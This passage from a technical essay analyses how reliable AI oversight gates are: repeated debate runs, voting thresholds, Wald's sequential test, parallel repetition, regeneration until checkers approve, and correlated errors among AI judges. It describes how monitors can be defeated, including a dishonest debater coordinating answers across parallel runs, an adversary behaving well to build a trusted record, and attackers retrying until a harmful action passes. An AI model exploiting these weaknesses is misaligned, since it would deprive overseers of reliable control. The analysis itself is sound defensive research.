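(1 − ρ^(−*d*))^*k*.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is (63/64)^*k*, which falls below 10⁻³ at *k* = 439 and below 10⁻⁷ at *k* = 1,024. These run counts are similar to those for majority voting at 3/5, and they grow quickly with the number of levels.

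| Levels *d* (with ρ = 4) | Chance that one run catches a lie | Runs for 10⁻³ | Runs for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 25 | 57 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 7,071 | 16,497 |
| 10 | About 1 in a million | 7.2 million | 16.9 million |

The number of repetitions needed is roughly ρ^*d* times the natural logarithm of one over the target error rate. Making arguments less sensitive reduces this number. With ten levels, lowering ρ from 4 to 3 cuts the last figure in the table from 16.9 million to about 950,000, but Alice can then defend fewer true claims. Another option is to run doubly-efficient debate on the same tree of subclaims, which needs only one human judgment. But the debaters' work then grows with the size of the whole tree, and a tree with ten levels and 99 subclaims per claim has nearly 10²⁰ claims at the bottom.

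With three levels, the operator can reject a false claim at its first loss, which comes after at most 64 runs on average, but a true claim has to go through all 1,024. In the accident case, 9,999 out of 10,000 consequential proposals are harmless, so the operator needs all 1,024 runs almost every time.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The rule of rejecting a claim after one loss depends on the judge never making mistakes. Suppose the judge mistakenly makes an honest Alice lose 0.1% of runs. She then wins all 1,024 runs with probability 0.999^1024, or about 36%, so the operator rejects about 64% of true claims. With the 439 runs for the looser target, the operator would still reject about 36% of them.

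The operator can fix this by doubling the number of runs to 2,000 and tolerating a few losses. Over those runs, an honest Alice loses about twice on average, while a liar loses at least 31 times. If the operator rejects a claim only after seven or more losses, it accepts a false claim with a probability of about 4 in 100 million and rejects a true one about 0.45% of the time, down from 64%.

Repetition works here because the judge's error rate is well below 1/64. With ten levels, a liar may lose only one run in a million because of the lie, while the judge's mistakes make honest and dishonest debaters alike lose one run in a thousand. We could not tell them apart with any practical number of runs. Deep arguments therefore need an extremely reliable judge as well as a huge number of runs.

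*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives bounds for a human checker who may make mistakes and who rejects a claim after any failed check. In one example, each check exposes a false claim with probability 80% if the person carries it out correctly. The person does so 98.5% of the time at first, and fatigue lowers this by 0.1 percentage points with each check. To accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the review needs between 2 and 11 checks. Fewer checks would let too many false claims pass, and more would give the person too many chances to fail a true claim by mistake.

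With the same figures, a review could just meet a false acceptance target of 10⁻⁷, which requires 11 checks, the maximum allowed. So few checks are enough because a false claim passes each one with a probability of only about 21%, compared with 63/64 for a run of the three-level debate.

### Choosing the acceptance rule

An operator can require approval from all *n* runs, from a majority, or from at least *k* of them. Raising *k* reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so both rates matter when comparing rules.

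Requiring all eight runs of doubly-efficient debate to approve a claim would lower the false acceptance rate from 40% to 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. But it would also lower the acceptance rate for correct claims from 60% to 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. Majority voting needs many more runs to keep both error rates low.

If a single run rarely rejects harmless actions, a stricter rule than a majority vote can work well. The earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The table shows what five runs would achieve at those rates if their errors were independent, which is unlikely when every run uses the same classifier.

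| Approvals required | Dangerous actions accepted | Harmless actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One run only | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 5 | 61% | Practically none |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 3.7% | Under 0.0001% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.36% | 0.016% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.014% | 2.0% |

Requiring four approvals out of five lowers both error rates compared with a single run. Requiring all five would meet the 10⁻³ target, but false rejections would be five times as frequent as with a single run.

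The required share of approvals should lie between the rates at which a single run approves bad and good instances. A majority is a poor choice when both rates are above one half. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined eight language-model judges on answers to mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. If every wrong answer had a 50.7% chance of approval and the calls were independent, a majority of 25 calls would accept about 53% of wrong answers, slightly more than a single call. Requiring 19 approvals out of 25 would accept 0.9% of the wrong answers and reject 0.12% of the correct ones.

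A higher threshold also saves runs when an operator can tolerate more errors of one kind. The company's budget allowed the gate to reject 1% of harmless consequential proposals. With doubly-efficient debate, requiring at least 189 approvals in 350 runs meets that limit and keeps false acceptances below 10⁻⁷. A majority vote takes 663 runs because it also pushes false rejections below 10⁻⁷, which the 1% limit doesn't require.

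### Stopping early

The verdict is usually settled before the last run, so the simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to stop once the required number of approvals has been reached or is out of reach. This cannot change the verdict, so the error rates stay the same. But it saves few runs, because a correct claim that passes each run with probability 3/5 needs about 315 runs on average to collect 189 approvals.

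The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing, saves more runs. After each run, the test compares how likely the verdicts so far would be if the claim were correct with how likely they would be if it were wrong. It stops when the ratio of these probabilities is high enough to accept the claim or low enough to reject it.

In doubly-efficient debate, a correct claim is approved with probability 3/5 and a wrong one with probability 2/5. An approval is therefore 1.5 times as likely for a correct claim as for a wrong one, and a rejection is 1.5 times as likely for a wrong claim as for a correct one. The likelihood ratio in favor of the claim being correct is 1.5 raised to the number of approvals minus the number of rejections, so the operator only has to track that difference.

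To keep both error rates below 10⁻³, the operator accepts when approvals lead by 18 and rejects when rejections lead by 18. This takes 90 runs on average, compared with 235 for a fixed majority vote. For 10⁻⁷, the required lead is 40, and the average is 200 runs instead of 663. If a false-rejection rate of up to 1% is acceptable, the operator can reject at a lead of 12 while still requiring a lead of 40 to accept. Testing a wrong claim then takes about 60 runs on average, and testing a correct one takes about 198. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer runs on average, whether the claim is right or wrong.

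Clear cases finish even sooner. A claim that passes 95% of its runs reaches a lead of 40 after about 44 runs. But if a claim passes exactly half of its runs, which would mean the protocol's guarantee had failed, a test that stops at a lead of 40 in either direction would take 1,600 runs on average. The operator should set a maximum number of runs and reject any claim that reaches it without a verdict.

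The required lead must be fixed in advance. If an operator checks the count after every run and accepts the first time approvals are ahead, a wrong claim that passes 2/5 of its runs would eventually be accepted with probability 2/3, which is worse than a single run. *ConSol* (2025), which uses Wald's test to decide when to stop sampling answers from a language model, criticises an earlier stopping rule for ignoring this effect. *BARS* (2026) describes another rule, which stops when the last few answers all agree. If an operator applied it to debate verdicts and required four identical ones in a row, the same wrong claim would pass 21% of the time.

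Some newer methods let the operator stop checking at any moment without raising the error rate. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the evidence for a claim starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. A failed check sets it to zero. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable false acceptance rate. If the claim is false, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who never has favourable odds. A gambler who starts with $1 in such a game can reach $1,000 with probability at most 1 in 1,000, no matter how they choose when to stop.

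The argument works as long as each check passes a false claim with at most the stated probability, whatever happened in earlier checks. This condition is weaker than full independence.

The stopping rule in *CITE* (2026) tests whether a particular answer is the one a language model gives most often, not whether it is correct. A wrong answer would pass if the model gave it more often than any other.

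### Running the protocol in parallel

Running hundreds of debates in sequence may take too long, so an operator will want to run them at the same time. A worst-case guarantee makes sequential repetition safe even if a dishonest debater remembers every earlier run, because the guarantee covers all strategies, including ones that use this memory, and the judge draws fresh random numbers each time. But when the debates run in parallel, a system that sees the questions from all of them before answering any can coordinate its answers.

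Complexity theorists have studied this problem in games where a referee questions two cooperating players who cannot communicate with each other. An overseer could question two copies of an AI system in the same way. If the players can win one game with probability at most *v*, their probability of winning *n* simultaneous games can still exceed *v*^*n*, although theorists once conjectured that it could not.

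Uriel Feige gave a simple counterexample. The referee gives Alice and Bob one random bit each. Each player must name one of the two players and state that player's bit. They win if they name the same player and both state the bit correctly. Whichever player they agree to name, the other has to guess that player's bit, so they win half the time.

Now the referee plays two games at once, and each player sees both of their own bits before answering. In the first game, both players name Alice. Alice states her first bit, and Bob guesses that it equals his second bit. In the second game, both name Bob. Bob states his second bit, and Alice guesses that it equals her first bit. Both guesses are right when Alice's first bit equals Bob's second, which happens half the time, and both are wrong otherwise. The players therefore win both games with probability 1/2 rather than 1/4.

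Ran Raz proved in *A parallel repetition theorem* that the chance of winning every game still falls exponentially, but at a rate that depends on the number of possible answers. Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, simplified the proof and gave an explicit bound,

(1 − (1 − *v*)³/6000)^(*n*/log *s*),

where *s* is the number of possible pairs of answers and the logarithm is to base 2. In Feige's game *v* is 1/2 and *s* is 16. To guarantee a winning probability below 10⁻³, the bound requires about 1.3 million parallel games, while 10 separate ones would be enough. Holenstein notes that a more careful analysis would improve the constant 6000.

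Parallel repetition can lower the error rate more slowly than separate repetition, and better proofs cannot remove this problem entirely. Raz, in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, analysed a family of games that players lose with probability 1/(2*m*), where *m* sets the size of the game. When *n* games are played separately, the chance of losing at least one at first grows in proportion to *n*. When they are played in parallel, good players can keep this chance on the order of √*n*/*m*, so winning 100 parallel games may be only about as hard as winning 10 separate ones. For three or more players, *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025) describes the general question as wide open.

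A similar difficulty arises with a single prover if the proof is secure only against provers with limited computing power, according to *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021). This matters for single-prover oversight protocols that rely on cryptography.

Operators of AI systems can restore the *v*^*n* rule by starting separate copies of the models for each run and showing each copy only the questions for that run, an option that the theory of these games does not assume. Even if the copies follow a plan made in advance, none of them can adjust its answers to questions it never sees. This works only if the copies share no memory, files or other channel.

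### Regenerating until the checkers approve

So far, a rejected instance has stayed rejected, but in practice the user still wants an answer, so the system often tries again. Watts and Sokol studied this arrangement in their 2026 paper *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* and called it Repeated Checking with Regeneration. A generator model proposes an output, and *n* checkers, which are separate runs of a language model with the same prompt, each vote on it. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise it discards the output and generates a new one, repeating until one is approved.

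Let *b* be the share of generated outputs that are bad, and let *G* and *F* be the probabilities that at least *k* of the *n* checkers approve a good and a bad output. Each attempt ends in acceptance with probability *A* = *bF* + (1 − *b*)*G*. The share of released outputs that are bad is

*bF* / *A*,

and the average cost of a released output is

(1 + *nc*) / *A*

times the cost of generating one output, where *c* is the cost of a check relative to the cost of generation. Watts and Sokol measured *b*, *c* and the approval rates on a small sample. They then searched for the values of *n* and *k* that reach each failure rate most cheaply.

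They tried the method on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a problem about a quadratic equation, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. Individual checkers voted to approve wrong answers 20.6% of the time and correct answers 72.9% of the time. In the second task, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to protect a passcode from an attack that had extracted it in 11 of 50 trials.

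Each experiment used six checkers and ran until the system had released 1,000 outputs. One estimate of the failure rate assumed that all bad outputs were equally likely to fool a checker. The other used a separate approval rate for each sampled output.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Mathematics task | Passcode task |
|---|---|---|
| Without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted, same approval rate for all bad outputs | 15.5% | 2.2% |
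| Predicted, separate approval rate for each output | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured | 15.6% | 3.2% |

In the mathematics task, each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one, close to the predictions of 6.4 and 6.5.

The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formulas produce the published predictions only with a threshold of three. With four, the first estimate would be about 3.7% for the mathematics task and 0.35% for the passcode task. The system accepted 42% of mathematics answers, which is also much closer to the 43% expected with a threshold of three than to the 31% expected with four. The agreement between prediction and measurement therefore supports the formulas, but anyone who copies the design should recalculate the threshold.

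Under both estimates, the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator spends more. On the mathematics task, reaching a one-in-a-trillion failure rate would cost 50 times as much as an unchecked answer under the first estimate and 109 times as much under the second. On the passcode task, it would cost 41 and 160 times as much. The second estimate is higher because the bad outputs that get through are mostly the ones that checkers find convincing.

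Even the second estimate cannot support a claim of one in a trillion, because it rests on 50 to 100 sampled outputs per task. The proof of exponential improvement requires that the output with the highest approval rate is safe, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible outputs is enormous. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 in the mathematics task were wrong but so persuasive that each checker approved it 95% of the time. A sample of 100 would probably not contain it, yet no choice of *n* and *k* could reduce the failure rate below about 0.26%. A threshold as strict as 45 approvals out of 50 would raise the failure rate, because correct answers would almost never pass and nearly half of the released answers would be that wrong one.

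Regeneration can also make the share of released answers that are wrong exceed the checkers' error rate. With three approvals out of six, the checkers let through about 10.6% of wrong answers in the mathematics task, but 15.5% of released answers are wrong because the system replaces each rejected answer with another that may also be wrong. This share rises as the generator becomes less accurate. If 99% of the generator's answers were wrong, 92% of the answers released with the same checkers would be wrong.

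Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts cannot make up for tests that miss errors. They let models retry programming problems until the code passed a basic set of tests, then checked that code with a larger set. Weaker models produced more code that passed the first set but failed the second. Some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and sometimes zero.

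For any one task, the chance that an accepted output is bad is the same on every attempt. Iyengar derives a formula in which a limit on attempts changes only how often the system accepts no output. Across many tasks, though, outputs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong, because easy tasks tend to finish earlier. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 10% of attempts wrong, and half are hard, with 99% wrong. With the checkers above, 12% of the outputs accepted on the first attempt would be wrong, and 78% of those accepted on the third. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for mathematical problems and reports that the share of approved answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed.

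An operator can therefore treat repeated rejections as a warning and hand the task to a person after two or three. The same limit keeps an attacker from retrying until a harmful action gets through.

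## Why shared errors limit repetition

The run counts for majority voting depend on errors being independent. Runs that share a model, a prompt or a judge tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do, extra runs repeat a mistake instead of outvoting it.

Errors on different instances can also be linked. If a gate fails to recognise a new kind of attack, it may accept every instance of that attack. Because these failures happen together, they can be much harder to recover from. Voting can still work on other instances, and the union bound still holds.

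### A few hard instances

Suppose a check errs 10% of the time on 99.9% of instances and 90% of the time on the remaining 0.1%. Its average error rate is 0.999 × 10% + 0.001 × 90%, or 10.08%. An operator who knew only this average would expect voting to work very well.

| Votes | Majority error expected from the average | Actual majority error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.08% | 10.08% |
| 5 | 0.88% | 0.95% |
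| 11 | 0.031% | 0.13% |
| 21 | 0.00015% | 0.10% |

With 21 votes, the majority is almost always right on ordinary instances and almost always wrong on hard ones. The overall error therefore approaches 0.1%, the share of hard instances, and more votes cannot push it lower. If the company's harmful proposals followed this pattern, voting would never quite reduce the error rate to the 10⁻³ that its accident budget requires.

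The problem is hard to see in a small test. With five votes, the actual error is less than a tenth higher than expected. The checks are independent on any given instance, and their errors are linked only because some instances are harder than others. When one check errs, the chance that a second errs on the same instance rises only from 10.08% to 10.71%.

The worst-case guarantee of doubly-efficient debate would rule out this pattern, but not if most people share a misconception about the hard instances.

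### Effective votes

The error correlation *r* measures how much more often two checks err together than they would by chance. If each check has an error rate of *e*, both err on the same instance with probability

*e*² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*).

When *r* is 0, there is no excess, and when *r* is 1, the checks always err together. In the example with hard instances, *r* is about 0.007.

To see what correlation costs, consider the share of wrong votes among *n* checks. Each vote has variance *e*(1 − *e*), and each pair of votes has covariance *r* · *e*(1 − *e*). Adding these up and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share:

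*e*(1 − *e*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *m* independent votes, the variance would be *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This *m* is the effective number of votes. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. When *r* = 0.01, 100 votes are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, 1,000 votes to about 91, and a million to just under 100. When *r* = 0.5, any number of votes is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

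The effective number shows when further votes stop being worth adding, but using it in formulas for independent runs can give badly misleading results. In the example with hard instances, the limit is about 142 effective votes. A majority of 142 independent votes would err less than once in 10³⁰ decisions, whereas the actual error is 1 in 1,000. The results differ because the effective number describes how much the share of wrong votes typically varies, while a majority vote fails on the rare instances where that share exceeds one half.

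### What *e* and *r* can guarantee

An operator who knows only *e* and *r* can still calculate a ceiling on the majority's error:

1. As before, *e*(*x*) is the chance that one check errs on instance *x*, but *x* now includes anything the checks share, such as a prompt. With very many checks, the majority is wrong if *e*(*x*) is above 1/2.
2. Across instances, *e*(*x*) has average *e* and variance *r* · *e*(1 − *e*), provided the checks are interchangeable and independent once *x* is fixed.
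3. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by at least *a*. The probability is at most the variance divided by the variance plus *a*². Here *a* is 1/2 − *e*.

As *n* grows, the majority's error therefore cannot settle above

*r* · *e*(1 − *e*) / (*r* · *e*(1 − *e*) + (1/2 − *e*)²).

With *e* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.01, this is 0.0009/0.1609, or about 0.56%. A correlation of 0.01 means that two checks both err on 109 instances in 10,000, compared with 100 if their errors were independent. Even so, the true majority error could be anywhere from zero to 0.56%, depending on which instances cause the errors. All three patterns in the table have *e* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.01.

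| Error rate of one check | Majority error with very many votes |
|---|---|
| 7% on half of instances, 13% on the other half | 0 |
| 100% on 0.11% of instances, 9.9% on the rest | 0.11% |
| Just over 50% on 0.56% of instances, 9.8% on the rest | 0.56% |

A majority vote fails once just over half the checks err. The same amount of correlation therefore causes more failures when it is spread over more instances, and in the worst pattern no instance fools every check.

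To guarantee a majority error below 10⁻³ from these two numbers alone, the operator would have to show that *r* is below about 0.0018. For 10⁻⁷, *r* would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁷, far lower than the correlations researchers have measured between AI models. An operator with a strict error budget therefore needs evidence about the hard instances.

For *e* = 0.1, the formula gives too high a ceiling when *r* is above 4/9, because it allows negative error rates. At *r* = 4/9, the ceiling is 20%, twice the error rate of a single check. The vote's error rate could reach that ceiling if just over half the checks erred on a fifth of instances and none erred on the rest. When *r* is 1, all the checks give the same verdict, so the vote is as reliable as one check.

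### Shared errors in debate

A 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, applies the formulas for effective votes and the ceiling to prover-estimator debate. Its author is new to the subject and says that nobody who works on debate protocols had checked the post. Both formulas are correct, but the post wrongly describes the worst case as a blind spot that makes all the evidence fail together. In the table above, such a blind spot produces only a fifth of the maximum error.

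The post also relies on a theorem about voting over independent pieces of evidence. That theorem uses the older definition of stability with ρ = 1/2, and the revised definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't allow a value that low.

In the earlier example of 99 papers, Alice says that 66 support a claim, so at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least 17 are wrong is below 10⁻¹⁸. If all 66 are always wrong together, the chance is 1%. The chance is highest when errors always occur in randomly chosen groups of exactly 17. It can then reach 66/17 × 1%, or about 3.9%, while each paper still has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

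The revised definition gives that 3.9% limit with ρ = 66/17. The limit already allows for shared errors, which is why it is much weaker than the figure for independent papers. Anyone who claims a lower figure has to show that the papers don't depend on the same dataset or contain the same mistake.

The post suggests estimating *r* from past debates and not relying on a vote when the ceiling is too high. This would help against ordinary mistakes, but the post acknowledges that a patient adversary could behave well until it had built up a good record.

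### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers ran into the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Advocates hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Engineers used the idea in safety systems in the 1980s. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if the programs disagreed.

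Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work does not guarantee independent failures. In their model, *e*(*x*) is the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on a random input with probability

(average of *e*(*x*))² + variance of *e*(*x*).

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. Independence therefore requires every input to be equally difficult, which is very unlikely in a real task. A low failure rate does not by itself make failures independent, because programs that rarely fail can still fail on the same few inputs.

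*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates the formula with five possible inputs and four possible programs. One randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If programs failed independently, two randomly chosen programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, more than 100 times as often.

Variation in difficulty does not always create a floor. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Voting can then make failures as rare as desired, but getting below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the five that would be enough if programs failed independently. In another example, some inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail. Reliability peaks at seven programs and falls as more are added.

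Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams worked in the same way. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. How difficult an input is then depends on the method, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

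Suppose method A fails on 2% of the inputs that involve dates and never on other inputs, while method B fails on 2% of the other inputs and never on those with dates. If half the inputs involve dates, each method fails 1% of the time. Two independent programs with that failure rate would fail together on one input in 10,000, but A and B never fail together. Forced diversity can therefore do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide programs among methods for some systems that fail only if every program fails. For systems that take a majority vote of three programs, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice.

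### The experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

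The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed. One program from Irvine failed on 97 cases, and one program from Virginia failed on 94 of those same cases.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs with different faults also failed together when the faults affected the same difficult inputs.

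Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment used casual methods, small programs and inadequate testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the published method, and that their programs failed less often than the critics' own programs in the experiments for which the critics reported failure rates.

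Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults, whereas a vote fails whenever a majority of programs err on the same input, even if their faults are different. The critics' own experiments had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested this with 20 programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that study reached the same conclusion as theirs.

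I think Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, but voting still helped in their experiment. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a majority of three failed on about 40, which made voting around 17 times more reliable on average. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on only about one case in a million. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were less reliable than some of the single programs.

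In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been one of the critics. Industry was divided too. Airbus used forced diversity in the A320's flight control software, while Boeing decided against separate software teams for the 777 because keeping them apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against errors in the requirements.

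Forms of variation that take less work sometimes help. Littlewood and colleagues describe fault-tolerant computers that ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of software failures. In another experiment, researchers reran some of the 27 programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%. The effect of rewording a question for an AI judge may be similarly unpredictable.

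Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are experimenting with the idea again. But versions all written by one model may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design redundant hardware often use a simple model of shared failures called the beta factor. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that make all the components fail at once, such as a flood or a faulty batch of parts. The remaining failures are independent. If each of *n* components fails with probability *p*, they all fail with probability of about

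((1 − β)*p*)^*n* + β*p*.

Adding components shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second.

Three weak classifiers that each miss one harmful proposal in ten would all miss the same one only once in 1,000 times if their errors were independent. With β = 10%, this happens about 1.07% of the time:

0.09³ + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0007 + 0.01.

A fourth classifier would reduce the result only to about 1.01%. Reaching 10⁻³ requires β to be below 1%, however many of these classifiers are used, and reaching the adversarial target of 10⁻⁷ requires it to be below one in a million.

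For redundant hardware, engineers often choose values of β between 1% and 10%, based on how well the design separates the components. Separate power supplies, separate locations and different manufacturers all justify a lower value. AI checks can fail together for other reasons, such as shared training data, so an operator should not simply reuse a hardware figure.

The model also assumes that a common cause defeats every component. That assumption suits a gate where any one classifier can block a proposal, but it can be too optimistic for a majority vote, which fails when just over half the checks err. In the earlier table, the pattern with a 0.11% majority error is a beta-factor model with β of about 1.1%. The worst pattern with the same correlation has a majority error five times as high.

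### Failures that arrive together

Dependence between instances can make many of them fail at once, even if each has an acceptably low chance of error. In the budget example, 1,000 companies each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of irreversible harm per year. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more suffer harm in the same year is about one in 10 million. But if all the companies use the same model and a single shared blind spot is the only possible cause of the harm, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 1,000 suffer it together.

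The expected number of companies that lose their records is one per year in both cases, and every company meets its budget. But while specialists can help a single company and its customers can go elsewhere, there may not be enough specialists or alternative suppliers when 1,000 companies lose their records in the same week.

Software failures tend to cluster because a program that fails on a particular input will usually keep failing on it until someone fixes the fault. An AI gate can also fail repeatedly once attackers find a proposal that it reliably accepts. The damage depends on how quickly the supplier blocks the attack. Suppose each of the 1,000 companies receives one such proposal a day, and one accepted proposal in ten does irreversible harm. If the supplier takes two days to block the attack, the companies suffer about 200 irreversible harms, compared with 25 if it takes six hours.

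Using different models limits how many companies one blind spot can affect, but it also means there are more blind spots. If the 1,000 companies are split into ten equal groups, each with its own model and an independent 1 in 1,000 annual chance of failure, a blind spot affects only 100 companies. But the chance that at least one group fails in a given year rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Splitting the companies up therefore reduces the expected damage only if 1,000 simultaneous failures would do more than ten times as much harm as 100.

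## Measuring and reducing shared errors in AI and human judges

Whether a second check is worth adding depends on how often it errs on the same instances as the first. Researchers have measured this for hundreds of AI models, mostly with three statistics that each measure something different.

### Three statistics and what they miss

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 200 wrong. Both are wrong on 80 of the questions, and on 40 of those they choose the same wrong option.

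*Agreement when both err* is 40 out of 80, or 50%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. Models that picked among three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. The measure ignores how often both models err, so it would still be 50% if they were both wrong on only two questions and gave the same wrong answer on one. It also can't help with a gate that gives yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same item are always the same.

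*Chance-adjusted similarity* starts from all the questions on which the models give the same answer. They are both right on 680 and share a wrong answer on 40, so they agree 72% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65.3%. The similarity is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess:

(0.72 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.19.

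*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models count as similar when their probabilities are close, even if their top choices differ. The baseline unrealistically treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen.

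The *error correlation* *r* is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.25, and the formula for effective votes uses this value. It doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match, which makes no difference for yes-or-no verdicts, but it can be misleading in two other ways.

When the checks have different error rates, *r* cannot reach 1. If one check errs on 10% of instances and the other on 5%, *r* cannot exceed about 0.69, even if the better check errs only where the worse one does. An operator who sees 0.69 might think the worse check adds some protection, when it would catch none of the better check's errors.

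The other problem is that *r* describes only pairs of checks. Suppose three checks each err on 10% of instances and every pair errs together on 1%, so *r* is 0 for each pair. All three might never err together, or they might do so on 1% of instances, ten times as often as independent checks would. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a larger group fail together. An operator with three or more checks has to count the instances where they all err.

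### Why someone has to know the right answers

If two checks approve the same 950 of 1,000 proposals, they may be right about all 950 or wrong about 50 of them, and their verdicts look the same either way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that when judges give numerical scores instead, neither the scores nor the disagreements between them can reveal a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

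Agreement between judges can look convincing when there is no reference to check it against. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the consensus of human experts.

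An operator can measure some properties of a judge without labels. For example, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that rewording an instruction shows whether the judge's verdicts depend on the wording. Finding out where a judge errs, and in which direction, requires labelled answers.

Using another AI model to supply the labels brings back the problem of shared errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the reference, less accurate models looked better than they were, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the reference model had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model judge written answers without a reference solution. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions,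 51% to 41%.

Human labels can be wrong too, and a wrong label makes every model that answered correctly appear to err at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. But the best of these models scored only 83.6%. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports that four mostly older models reached 95.6% on the same benchmark by taking their most common answer. I suspect the grading or the test conditions explain some of Chen's 17 shared failures.

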